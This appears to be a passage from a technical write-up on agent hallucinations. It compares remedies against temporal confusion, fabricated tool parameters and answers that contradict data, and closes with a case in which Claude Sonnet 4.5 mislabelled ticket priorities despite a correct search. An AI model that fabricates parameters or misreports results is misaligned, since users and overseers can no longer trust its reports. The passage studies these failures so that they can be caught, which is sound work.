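| Remedy | Temporal confusion | Fabricated parameter | Answer that contradicts the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with rubrics | Helps if a wrong date spoils the answer | Misses inventions the agent recovers from | Helps if a criterion covers the claim |
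| Rewarding "I don't know" | Little help when the agent already has the date | Could help, but untested on tool calls | Little help when the agent already has the data |
| State store | Retires old facts, though the model may still act on them | Supplies known identifiers | Gives the model clean data but doesn't check its answer |
| Rereading before an action | Catches facts that have changed | Catches values that match nothing or the wrong record | No effect on the final answer |
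| Checking a draft against changed facts | Catches plans based on old facts | No effect on earlier tool calls | Catches only conflicts with facts that changed |
| Verifier with the full run | Has the evidence but may miss the error | Has the evidence but may miss the error | Has the evidence but may miss the error |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's mislabelled tickets are the hardest of the original cases to address without checking the answer itself. The priorities hadn't changed, the search was correct, and Claude had no reason to say "I don't know". A state store would have given Claude the same word, "normal", that it had already misreported. If the agent returns its report as a table with ticket numbers, ordinary code can compare each label with the search results.
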